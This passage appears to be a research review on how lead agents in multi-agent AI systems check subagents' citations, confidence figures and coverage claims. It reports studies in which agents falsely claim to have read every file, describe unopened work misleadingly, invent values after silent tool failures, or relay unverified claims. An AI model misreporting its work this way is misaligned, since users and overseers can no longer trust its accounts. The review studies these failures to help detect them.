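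Hirsch and colleagues report the lowest figures, from running three open-source systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. They measured citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that are supported by the citations they have. AI-Q scored 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 7.1%. This measure counts a missing citation as a failure, whereas Onweller and colleagues graded only citations that were present. In a second test of AI-Q, on 50 tasks, recall was 64.5%, but citation precision, which grades only the citations given, was 87.6%. A lead agent that checks every citation in a report can still overlook claims that have no citation.

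Hirsch and colleagues then asked which agent had introduced each error. Their grading model first collects every passage in the agent's input that might support a given sentence. If those passages together don't fully support the sentence, the agent has added something of its own. If they do, the model sets aside any passages that arrived without a citation and checks whether the rest are still enough. Finally, it keeps only the passages whose citations the agent carried over into the sentence. If only this last check fails, the agent had a good source but lost the citation. On 50 sentences, the procedure gave the same label as human annotators 76% of the time.

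By this method, 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports started with the lead agent, and about 70% of the lead agent's errors were citation mistakes. In MS-Agent, 52.6% of the errors started with the lead agent, and final reports sometimes cited another agent's notes instead of the source document. These shares are probably too high, because the procedure works backward from the final report and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. If a researcher and the lead agent both mishandled a claim, only the lead agent is blamed. Even so, a lead agent can clearly receive a well-supported claim and pass it on without the evidence.

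Two simple changes to AI-Q seemed to help. When the lead agent received verbatim extracts instead of the researchers' notes, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. When it kept the notes but was also told not to use uncited information, recall rose to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. The quality of the reports barely changed. The test had only 50 tasks and the standard errors on recall were 3 to 4 points, so the recall gains of about 5 points could be due to chance.

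Asking an agent to revise its report can also damage the citations. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that OpenAI's research agent lost an average of 7.0 supported claims and 11.2 citations when it revised a report. After another agent, Sonar, reviewed its own drafts, 68% of the new versions had no citations. A lead agent that sends a report back for correction therefore has to check the evidence again in the revised version.

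### How can the lead agent trace a claim that rests on several steps?

A quotation may be enough when a claim rests on one document. The claim that a trial backup was encrypted rests on a series of steps, including the settings, the backup command, the resulting file and the attempt to read it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a program that records such steps and arranges them in a claim-to-evidence graph, a network of nodes joined by labelled links called edges. It builds the graph in five steps:

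1. While an agent works, LEDGER logs events such as the start and end of each tool call and copies the session's transcript unchanged.
2. A conventional program divides the transcript into trace records, such as messages, tool calls and results. It also records any part it doesn't recognise, so that gaps remain visible.
3. A language model, the tracer agent, groups related records into evidence nodes. A command and its output form one node, while files, tables and plots have nodes of their own.
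4. The tracer agent groups evidence nodes into workflow nodes, each of which represents a phase of the work: context, planning, inspection, execution, validation or the final claim.
5. The tracer agent adds edges of six types: *frames*, *uses*, *produces*, *informs*, *checked_by* and *supports*.

A reviewer can then work backwards from a claim. In the backup example, a *supports* edge would link the claim to the failed attempt to read the file without the key. A *checked_by* edge would link that attempt to the backup, and a *produces* edge would link the backup to the command that made it. The reviewer can open the original records at each node. If the claim has no *supports* edge, either the agent had no evidence for it or the tracer agent missed the evidence.

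Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, running GPT-5.5. In one, the agent cleaned a file of hourly air-quality measurements and described the daily pattern of each pollutant. Its first script crashed because an optional software package was missing. The graph linked the crash to the repair and the successful second run, and the final claim to the tables and plot behind it.

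In the other session, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks, to find the shortest path through a given list of points. The agent checked how similar functions handle missing points only after the first version had passed its tests. It then added a safeguard and another test. In its closing message, the agent reported a single passing run. The graph showed which test covered which behaviour, so a reviewer could see how much the message established.

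These are demonstrations, and Kim and colleagues didn't measure how often the graph is correct or whether it helps reviewers find more mistakes. Everything above the trace records is the tracer agent's interpretation, which they warn may be incomplete, unstable or wrong. They therefore call the graph an aid to auditing and keep the original records available. A lead agent that relies on a *supports* edge without opening the records is trusting another model's unchecked claim.

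Kim and colleagues designed LEDGER for human reviewers. A lead agent could use the same graph, but only if the software gave it access to the subagent's log, which it normally can't see. The tracer agent also has to read that log, which uses tokens. Tracing the evidence this way might be worthwhile for the payments company if its decision depended on a test a subagent had run, but not if it depended on one sentence in a manual.

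### Do lead agents make the check?

Lan and colleagues instruct their lead agent to verify and understand any information that changes the direction of its research before relying on it. The agent opens pages more often than it searches, which they take as a sign that it is verifying information. But a lead agent also opens pages to look things up for itself, and a count of calls by type doesn't separate these lookups from verification. They also trained this model on examples produced under their own rules, so its habits are weak evidence of how other lead agents behave.

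There is some evidence that Claude Opus 5, a leading commercial model, skips this check. Before Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 in July, it had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the alignment section with internal records. The resulting review criticised the draft for not discussing how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. It said that internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said that it planned to analyse settings with subagents in future. Anthropic gave no rate, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

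Checking every citation would use up much of the effort that delegation saves. Checking a few at random takes less effort but can miss the citation for a fact that a decision depends on. If 23% of a report's citations are faulty, about the rate for the best model in Onweller and colleagues' study, three random checks will find at least one faulty citation only about 54% of the time. The lead agent should always check the citation for the decisive fact and use random checks only to judge how careful the rest of the report is.

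Telling the lead agent to check the evidence may not be enough. In the payments example, the software could stop the lead agent from starting the move until the log shows that the agent has opened the page cited for encrypted backups. Since an agent can open a page without reading it properly, the software could also require it to copy out the supporting passage, and then check that the passage appears on the page.

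## How much does a subagent's stated confidence tell the lead agent?

A lead agent that can't check every claim has to choose which ones to check first. Stated confidence is an obvious guide because a subagent can report it in a few tokens. In the payments example, subagent A gave its claim a confidence of 0.85, and subagent B gave the opposite claim 0.70. How useful those numbers are depends on what each subagent meant by them and how often claims given similar confidence turn out to be true.

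### What does the figure describe?

A's 0.85 could describe at least four things. It could be the probability that one claim is true, or that the whole answer is right, including everything it depends on. It could also be a grade for the source, since a vendor's release notes are usually reliable, or a measure of how much of the relevant material A searched. These can differ widely. A might be 95% sure that the notes are accurate but 50% sure that it has looked everywhere it should, because it never checked the editions.

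Researchers don't all ask agents for the same thing. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has an agent attach a figure cₜ to every step, with the target

cₜ ≈ P(Y = 1 | hₜ)

where hₜ is the history so far and Y is 1 if the whole task eventually succeeds. Earlier work asked whether the current step was correct, but a long task often has several good next steps, so that question may have no clear answer. A lead agent would misread such a figure if it took it as a judgement on the latest finding.

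How closely stated confidence matches accuracy also depends on when the agent is asked. *DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked small search agents to rate their confidence twice, once after the last search and once after writing the answer. The agents had the same material both times, yet in all four models tested the first rating was closer to the actual accuracy. Altering a model's internal activity at the first rating changed the second rating about five times as much as altering it at the answer, so the second rating seems largely to repeat the first. These models had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, so the effect may not carry over to larger ones.

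A single confidence figure for a whole report can hide doubt about the claim that matters most. Suppose a report makes ten claims, nine with confidence 0.98 and the decisive one with 0.50. The average is 0.93, the minimum is 0.50, and the probability that all ten claims are true is 0.42 if the errors are independent. A lead agent given only the average would probably accept the report. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes software that avoids this by splitting an answer into claims of at most 15 words and scoring each one. The software combines the scores, by mean or minimum, only when a decision needs a single figure.

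Even if a subagent's confidence in each claim is accurate, the lead agent can't calculate from those figures alone how likely it is that the whole report is true. If two claims are each true 80% of the time, both are true 80% of the time when their errors always coincide, but only 60% when they never do. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show that the same holds for the steps of an agent's run, and they found that errors at different steps of real runs are linked.

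The confidence field should therefore contain only the probability that one claim, as worded, is true. Source quality belongs in the evidence field, and search completeness belongs in the coverage field.

### Calibration and discrimination

A subagent is well calibrated if its confidence figures match how often its claims are true, so that about 85 of every 100 claims it puts at 0.85 are true. It discriminates well if it tends to give true claims higher figures than false ones. A subagent can do either without the other. If 60% of its claims are true and it gives every claim 0.60, it is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help the lead agent choose which claims to check. If it gives every true claim 0.95 and every false one 0.90, it is badly calibrated, but a lead agent that knew to set a cutoff between those two figures could separate the true claims from the false ones.

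The Brier score reflects both properties. For N claims with stated confidences pᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false,

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − zᵢ)²

A Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. A false claim scores 0.7225 when stated at 0.85 and 0.36 at 0.60. A true claim scores 0.0225 at 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.60. If 60% of a subagent's claims are true, it would average 0.3025 by stating them all at 0.85 and 0.24 by stating them all at 0.60. Even stating them all at 0.50, which always scores 0.25, would be better than stating them all at 0.85.

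Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration alone. It sorts the claims into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its claims that are true:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of claims in bin m, accₘ is the share of those claims that are true, and confₘ is their average confidence. The subagent that always states 0.60 has an ECE of 0. If 60% of the other subagent's claims are true and its two confidence figures fall in separate bins, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.39.

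The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

One of the small search models that Xu and colleagues studied shows why a lead agent needs both measures. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes a model's confidence less extreme, cut the model's ECE from 0.518 to 0.151, while its AUROC went from 0.552 to 0.538. The corrected confidence scores were much closer to the model's accuracy, but they were no more useful for identifying its mistakes.

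### Ways to obtain a figure

The easiest way to learn how confident a subagent is is to ask it. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) told search agents to end each answer with a whole number from 0 to 100 showing how sure they were that it was correct. This didn't seem to hurt performance. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 30.49% on BrowseComp with the request, compared with the 30.0% its developer published.

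The best time to ask for a subagent's confidence is at the end of its search. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' stated confidence at every step of long searches. Halfway through, it predicted the outcome with an average AUROC of no more than 0.60, but by the end this had risen to 0.85. They think early confidence is a poor predictor because agents keep changing direction. On BrowseComp, 86.8% of runs contained at least one such change, and the average was 8.5 per run.

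The weakness of asking a subagent for its confidence is that it has to assess its own work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent tends to justify an action it has already committed to rather than criticise it.

Another way to judge an answer's reliability is to repeat the task and count how often the runs agree. This doesn't require the model to judge itself, but eight runs cost about eight times as much as one. Li and colleagues tested two models, comparing stated confidence from single runs with ten measures of consistency across eight runs. Stated confidence had the higher AUROC on BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. Some consistency measures did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where the best reached 0.822 for GLM-4.7, compared with 0.744 for stated confidence. Agreement also means little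 when the runs all rely on the same bad source.

A separate scorer can instead estimate confidence from the subagent's log. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) introduces one that uses the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. The scorer computes 48 features from these probabilities, such as how they change from step to step, and combines the features in a simple weighted formula. On Humanity's Last Exam, ECE was 0.656 for stated confidence and 0.031 for the scorer, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, AUROC rose more, from 0.593 to 0.706, and ECE fell from 0.454 to 0.102.

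This scorer takes very little compute to run. But a developer must first collect runs with known outcomes, and some commercial models don't come with access to token probabilities. The lead agent normally can't see the log, so the software would have to run the scorer and add its score to the report.

A second model instance can also act as the scorer. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had model instances review proposed software changes and estimate the chance that they worked. A standard review cost $0.23 per task. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate nearly doubled the number of steps and raised the cost to $0.52.

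### How well do agents' figures match their results?

Research on language models' confidence began with single questions. Kaddour and colleagues describe a 2022 study that found models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. A subagent has a harder task because it has to judge an answer built from web pages of mixed quality and its own earlier steps.

Agents are heavily overconfident on long searches. Li and colleagues tested five openly available models on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and Humanity's Last Exam. The agents' final confidence averaged 65%, but they were right 31% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.34, the same as the gap between those two numbers, which can happen only if the agents were overconfident at practically every level of confidence. Ou and colleagues found a similar pattern on BrowseComp. Even the better of their two models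 was right on at most 53% of the answers it gave with 90–94% confidence. Ou and colleagues may have made this worse by telling the agents to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find one.

*LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) reports the same problem in commercial models on 544 search questions designed to be harder than BrowseComp. Calibration error is again the gap between confidence and accuracy.

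| Model | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.62% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.32% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.29% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.02% | 48% |

The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Some models left out the confidence field, which makes the measured calibration errors less reliable, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. The questions were also extremely hard, which leaves a lot of room for overconfidence. On the easier *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), where agents search a fixed collection of documents, OpenAI's o3 answered 49.28% of questions correctly with a calibration error of only 12.58%. So overconfidence on this scale isn't inevitable, but a lead agent can't assume that one model's calibration applies to another.

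Searching may itself inflate confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter model working from memory with versions that could use tools, on questions that every version got wrong. On one set of factual questions, average confidence in the wrong answers was 0.879 from memory and 0.948 for a version trained to search. On competition mathematics, it fell from 0.968 from memory to 0.868 for a version trained to run code. Xuan and colleagues point out that faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. Their model was very small, but their explanation fits subagent A, which found release notes mentioning the feature and got no signal to look further.

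On search tasks, discrimination is better than calibration (the final AUROC was 0.85), and low confidence is especially informative. When Li and colleagues flagged every answer with confidence below 0.80, 95% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with 62% of all answers. But the flags caught only 46% of the wrong answers. Raising the threshold to 0.90 caught 76%, and 88% of the flagged answers were wrong. These figures imply that roughly four in five answers with confidence between 0.80 and 0.90 were wrong. A question about a database feature is much easier than those questions, so A's answer, with confidence 0.85, is probably more likely to be right than theirs were, but we can't tell how much more likely from the confidence alone.

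Studies of programming tasks disagree. Kaddour and colleagues tested three leading models of the time on 100 software repair tasks. As a reviewer, Gemini 3 Pro put the average chance of success at 77% when the true rate was 22%. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separated successes from failures, was between 0.51 and 0.58, close to guessing. On command-line tasks, however, Li and colleagues found final AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87 for three models.

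The difference may come from who gave the estimate. In the command-line tests, the agent that had done the work rated itself after seeing the output of every command. The reviewers saw only the task and the finished change, and could read the code but not run it. If that is the reason, the lead agent should ask the subagent that did the work how confident it is. Differences between the tasks and models could also explain the gap.

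Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence, but GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad changes by almost the same amount. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad changes, which suggests that they found some real faults, although with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

In tests of four models on runs of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, which software can easily count. Before relying on stated confidence, a developer should check that it predicts errors better than the length of the run does.

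### Combining two confidence figures

Probability theory has a rule for combining A's 0.85 with B's 0.70 if both subagents answer the same question, their errors are independent, and both start from even odds. The rule uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false.

A's confidence of 0.85 that the database supports encrypted backups gives odds of 0.85/0.15 = 5.67. B's confidence of 0.70 that it doesn't leaves 0.30 for the claim, which gives odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. Multiplying them gives

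5.67 × 0.43 = 2.43

and 2.43/(1 + 2.43) = 0.71. On these figures, there is a 71% chance that the database supports encrypted backups.

Now suppose that claims stated at either figure are in fact true 60% of the time. A's report then gives odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.50, and B's gives 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. Their product is 1, so the probability is 0.50. The lead agent is back where it started, because the whole case for "yes" came from the difference between 0.85 and 0.70. (Votes weighted by confidence depend on such differences in the same way.)

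The suppositions are also doubtful. Starting from even odds may be wrong if, for example, 80% of comparable databases support encrypted backups. If both subagents knew this and included it in their figures, multiplying their odds would count it twice, so the lead agent would have to divide by the starting odds of 4. The result is 2.43/4 = 0.61, or a probability of 0.38. The same two reports now favour "no", because A's 0.85 is barely above the starting 80%, while B's figure is far below it.

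Independence matters most when reports agree. If A and B had both said yes at 0.85, the rule would give 0.97. If claims made at 0.85 are true only 60% of the time, putting 0.60 into the rule for each report would give 0.69. If the subagents also always made the same mistakes, the second report would leave the answer at 0.60. Shared mistakes are common even between models from different companies. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict success before any work began, all three made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

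In the payments example, the two subagents also answered slightly different questions, since A read about version 4.2 and B about the community edition of 4.1. The calculation would therefore be invalid even if their figures were perfectly calibrated. It would also be unlikely to settle the decision. If the company would lose nine times as much from a wrong move as it would gain from a right one, it should move only when the probability that moving is right is above 0.90. None of the results for the two conflicting reports is close to that threshold, so in each case the lead agent should open the documents.

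### Is an uncalibrated figure better than none?

Some developers may prefer to drop the confidence field. A figure such as 0.85 looks like a measurement even when the subagent had no basis for it, and a lead agent may use it directly in a calculation like the one above. Without the field, the lead agent would have to judge each claim by its evidence.

To decide what to check first, the lead agent needs only the ranking of the confidence figures, not probabilities. Overconfidence therefore does no harm here if it raises every figure without changing the ranking. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* concludes the same from its own tests, treating agents' figures as useful for ranking but not as probabilities until someone has recalibrated them.

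Most of this evidence comes from ranking answers to different questions, though, and an agent could do well at that just by recognising which questions are hard. A lead agent with two conflicting reports has to compare answers to the same question. Zhao and colleagues ran a more relevant test, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered each question 16 times. A single run was right 9.3% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right on 38.3% of questions. Choosing the answer with the highest stated confidence gave the right answer on 24.6% of questions, nearly two-thirds of those that at least one run got right.

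That result supports keeping the confidence field, at least when the subagents run the same model on the same brief. It doesn't justify comparing confidence figures from different models, whose overconfidence can differ as much as GPT-5.5's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's did. The result also covers only whole answers, so it doesn't show how well the figures rank separate claims within one report.

A developer can make the figures more useful by keeping a record of which claims later proved true. If 30 of 50 past claims stated at about 0.85 were true, the software can show the lead agent 0.60 instead, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Such a correction can't supply discrimination that the original figures lacked. For the GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers, it cut the ECE to 0.01, but with an AUROC of 0.58 most of the corrected figures must lie near the overall success rate of 35%. (Developers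 can also train models to state better figures.)

Until it has such a record, the lead agent should use the confidence figures only to decide what to check first. It might open B's manual before A's release notes, because B was less sure. It should still open both, since the company's decision depends on which report is right.

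## Do subagents say truthfully what they did not check?

Subagent A reported a confidence of 0.85 without having checked the editions, and the lead agent could learn of that gap only from the coverage record. If the record is accurate, the lead agent can send another subagent to check what was missed. Otherwise, it will assume that a subagent read the missing document and found nothing important in it.

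### What a coverage record contains

Suppose the brief on encrypted backups had named three sources: the manual, the release notes and a page comparing the editions. Subagent B's record was "Examined the manual. Did not check the release notes." A fuller version might look like this:

| Entry | Subagent B's record |
|---|---|
| Assigned | Manual (40 chapters), release notes, edition comparison page |
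| Opened | Three chapters of the manual |
| Read in full | One chapter, on backups |
| Searches | "encrypted backup" in the manual: no results |
| Failed searches | "backup" on the vendor's support site: login required |
| Skipped | 37 chapters, the release notes, the edition comparison page |
| Reasons | The other chapter titles looked unrelated, and B took the manual to be complete. |

B's short version was true, but few readers would guess that "examined the manual" meant opening three of its forty chapters. "Opened" and "read in full" therefore need separate entries.

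The record also has to distinguish three statements that are easy to confuse. "Not found" means the subagent searched and got no results. "Not searched" means it didn't look. "Does not exist" is a claim about the world and needs evidence that the search covered every place where the thing could be. B's search supports only "not found" in one manual, but B reported that the database does not support encrypted backups, which is a "does not exist" claim.

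A search can also go wrong without producing an error. The essay *“Not found” is not “does not exist”* describes an agent that searched a chat workspace to verify an event, found no record of it, and wrongly told the user that it had never happened. One query put a person's display name in a field that expected an ID, and the chat service returned an empty list instead of rejecting the query. Another query produced so much output that the software wrote it to a file, which the agent never opened. Searches also miss things because an index is out of date, the agent is looking in the wrong account, or the material uses different words from the query.

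The essay recommends a positive control: a search for something known to be there, using the same tool and the same filters. The agent in the story ran a test query, but without the faulty filter. If B searches the manual for "full backup", which has its own section, and gets nothing, the empty result for "encrypted backup" is no evidence that the feature is missing. A successful control still wouldn't show that B chose the right words, since the manual might call the feature "protected dumps".

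An agent can establish that something is absent from a finite collection if it searches the whole collection and the search works. For example, it might report that "none of the release notes for versions 4.0 to 4.2 contains the word 'encryption'." Because this claim includes the documents and the word searched for, the lead agent can judge whether they fit the question.

### How much does a failed search show?

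The answer depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the thing exists, and d the probability that the search would find it if it does. If the search never finds things that aren't there, then after it fails

P(exists | not found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If something is as likely to exist as not, and a search that would find it 90% of the time finds nothing, the probability that it exists falls to 0.05/0.55, or 9%. If the search would find it only 30% of the time, the probability falls to 0.35/0.85, or 41%. If the search could never find it (d = 0), the probability stays at 50%. A manual for version 4.1 can't describe a feature that first appeared in 4.2, so B couldn't have ruled out such a feature by reading it, however carefully.

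The starting probability matters too. If 80% of comparable databases support encrypted backups, the probability that this one does is still 74% after the weaker search finds nothing, and 29% after the stronger search finds nothing.

Repeating a weak search helps only if the new search could succeed where the last one failed. Two independent failed searches with d = 0.3 leave the probability at 33%, and it takes seven to bring it below 9%. A second subagent that runs the same query in the same search tool will fail whenever the first did, so the probability stays at 41%.

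Nobody will know d exactly, but a good coverage record lets the lead agent tell a search that was nearly certain to succeed from one that probably wasn't. The subagent's judgment that it has searched enough is a poor substitute for that record. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on sites that steer buyers towards worse products. Agents often said they had searched enough, whether or not they went on to find the best product. On the hardest tasks, all 50 failed runs of GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at the first of 88 pages of results.

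### How often do agents admit a gap?

Smyth and colleagues built a test called OverclaimBench to measure this. It has five tasks in which an agent reviews a set of files and writes a one-page brief:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a security review of a company's infrastructure settings (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- a check of 240 mathematical proofs
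- a plan for a software team's next work period, based on 519 documents.

The tasks are long but feasible. Even the largest set of files fills only 76% of the smallest context window among the commercial models. Each set contains one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. The prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped its review.

Eight commercial models ran in their makers' programming tools, and four openly available models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. There were 1,140 runs in total.

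A program measured coverage from the log, counting a file as touched if a tool call's output included at least one line found in no other file. This standard is lenient, since an agent could touch a thousand-line file by seeing one such line. When an agent left files untouched, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of those files and judged whether the agent had disclosed the gap.

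| Outcome | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | |
| Missed files and said so | 152 | 19.6% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 27.5% |
| Missed files and claimed to have covered everything | 409 | 52.8% |

Agents left files untouched in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they claimed full coverage or hid the gap. Claude Opus 5 did so least often, in 59.0% of its incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6 Luna most often, in 96.2%. Of the 988 reports in which the agent admitted no gap, only 37% were for complete reviews.

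In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof out of 240 and reported that it had read all of them in full. Other reports misled without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. Compiling a file checks that the computer can process it but doesn't put its text in the agent's context. These models could also report honestly. In another run on the proofs, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 line by line, said which folders they came from, and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

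Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

### What the hidden gaps cost

Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the planted defects. Those that left a gap in coverage without mentioning it missed 42.0%, and those that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2%, about 1.8 times the rate for complete reviews. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was unfinished.

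These rates can go into the formula for failed searches. If the odds that a particular defect exists are even before a review, and a complete review doesn't report it, the probability that it exists falls to 0.324/1.324, or 24%. If the review falsely claims to be complete, the probability falls only to 37%. A lead agent that believes the false claim will therefore use 24% when it should use 37%.

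Whether the agent saw the relevant lines mattered far more than anything else. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when every line needed to identify it had appeared in their context, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. So if the probability of a defect was 50% before the review, a clean report from an agent that never saw the relevant lines leaves it at almost exactly 50%. These figures pool easy and hard defects, so they won't transfer directly to other reviews, but differences in difficulty can't explain so large a gap.

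Smyth and colleagues list several limits. They used only five tasks. They made the file collections large and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have counted against Anthropic's models. Models that recognise a test may behave better than usual, so the real rates may be higher. When they repeated the judge's decision eight times for each incomplete run, all eight decisions agreed for 91.1% of those runs, which shows that the judge is consistent but not that its decisions are correct.

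Similar failures occur outside file reviews. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that pursue a patient's case over many steps, 233 of the 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion (32%) came from runs with required outcomes still missing. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected users' accounts of what went wrong when they delegated work, and 10.3% of these accounts involved an agent that misdescribed its own actions. One user found that an agent had not changed one of the 15 files it said it had changed. The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often agents misdescribe their actions across all delegated work.

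### Does requiring subagents help?

Smyth and colleagues ran a further experiment of 1,200 runs with six of the models. The instructions required the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the review in half of the runs and forbade it in the other half. Everything else stayed the same, and the program counted a file as touched if the lead agent or a subagent had seen a line of it.

Delegation made the reviews better. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, the share of lines read from 67.0% to 87.3%, and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But when a review was still incomplete, the final report hardly ever made that clear.

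| Model | Incomplete reviews per 100, subagents forbidden | Incomplete reviews per 100, subagents required | Share hiding the gap, forbidden | Share hiding the gap, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 | 57 | 60.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 6 | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | 22 | 64.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61 | 22 | 95.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75 | 64 | 93.3% | 100% |
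| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | 24 | 95.7% | 100% |

Here "hiding the gap" includes false claims of full coverage. Over all six models, the share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

This doesn't prove that delegation makes agents less honest. Requiring subagents turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones, and the reviews that stayed incomplete may have been the kind in which agents would have hidden the gap anyway. Some of the percentages also rest on very few reviews, such as the 83.3% for Claude Opus 5, which is five out of six. Misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 out of 600 because fewer reviews were incomplete. Without subagents, 48% of the reports that mentioned no gap came from complete reviews, compared with 69% with subagents. Even with subagents, a lead agent or user who took such a report to mean that the review was complete would be wrong nearly a third of the time.

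The experiment also doesn't show whether the subagent or the lead agent hid the gap, because the judge read only the final report, which the lead agent wrote. A subagent may have told the lead agent that it had read every file when it hadn't, or it may have admitted the gap and the lead agent left that out. Subagents would need to keep better records of what they covered in the first case, and the lead agent would need to pass those records on in the second. Someone would have to grade the subagents' own reports against their logs to find out which happened.

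### Gaps the agent doesn't notice

An agent may give a false coverage record because it has lost track of what it checked, without intending to lie. *When Is Enough Not Enough?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this in search agents, using 215 questions whose answers must meet at least three conditions. For example, a question might ask for a singer who meets four requirements, and the agent has to confirm all four.

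For each candidate answer and each condition, a separate model recorded two things after every step: whether the search results supported the condition, and whether the agent's reasoning treated it as met. Ko and colleagues call an answer underverified if the agent settles on it while the evidence for at least one condition is missing or negative. They use the term "illusory completion" for the mistaken belief that the task is finished. They found four patterns:

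- The agent asserts that a condition holds without any evidence.
- It overlooks a search result that contradicts a condition.
- It repeats similar searches without learning anything new, then stops.
- It stops without ever considering one of the conditions.

Even the most accurate existing agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, gave underverified answers to 52.1% of the questions. On about 19% of the questions, its answer was correct but underverified. A lead agent that grades its subagents only on correctness would never notice these cases, and the same habit of skipping checks will produce a wrong answer when the unchecked condition matters.

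Ko and colleagues then gave agents a running list of which conditions the evidence supported, updated after each step. For an agent built on the openly available model gpt-oss-120b, the share of underverified answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8%, and accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. Forcing the same agent to keep searching without the list reduced underverified answers almost as much, to 52.9%, but accuracy reached only 41.3% and the searches were much longer. Tongyi DeepResearch gained little from the list, though it needed about a third as many steps. In the gpt-oss-120b test, the same model produced the list and judged which answers were underverified, which may exaggerate the drop in underverified answers. A different model judged accuracy, so the accuracy gain is more convincing. All these agents date from 2025 or are based on models from that year.

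Agents also report failures more reliably when the failures are explicitly flagged. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts such as an account balance, then made the tool return nothing usable. When the tool's reply was marked as an error, the model never gave a dishonest answer. When the reply was marked "ok" but the value was blacked out, the model invented a value, passed on the useless one or gave a false excuse in 45.3% of cases. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) similarly found that agents detected faults 32 percentage points less often when no error message came with them. An agent that never opens a file gets even less warning, because it makes no tool call and so has no result to react to.

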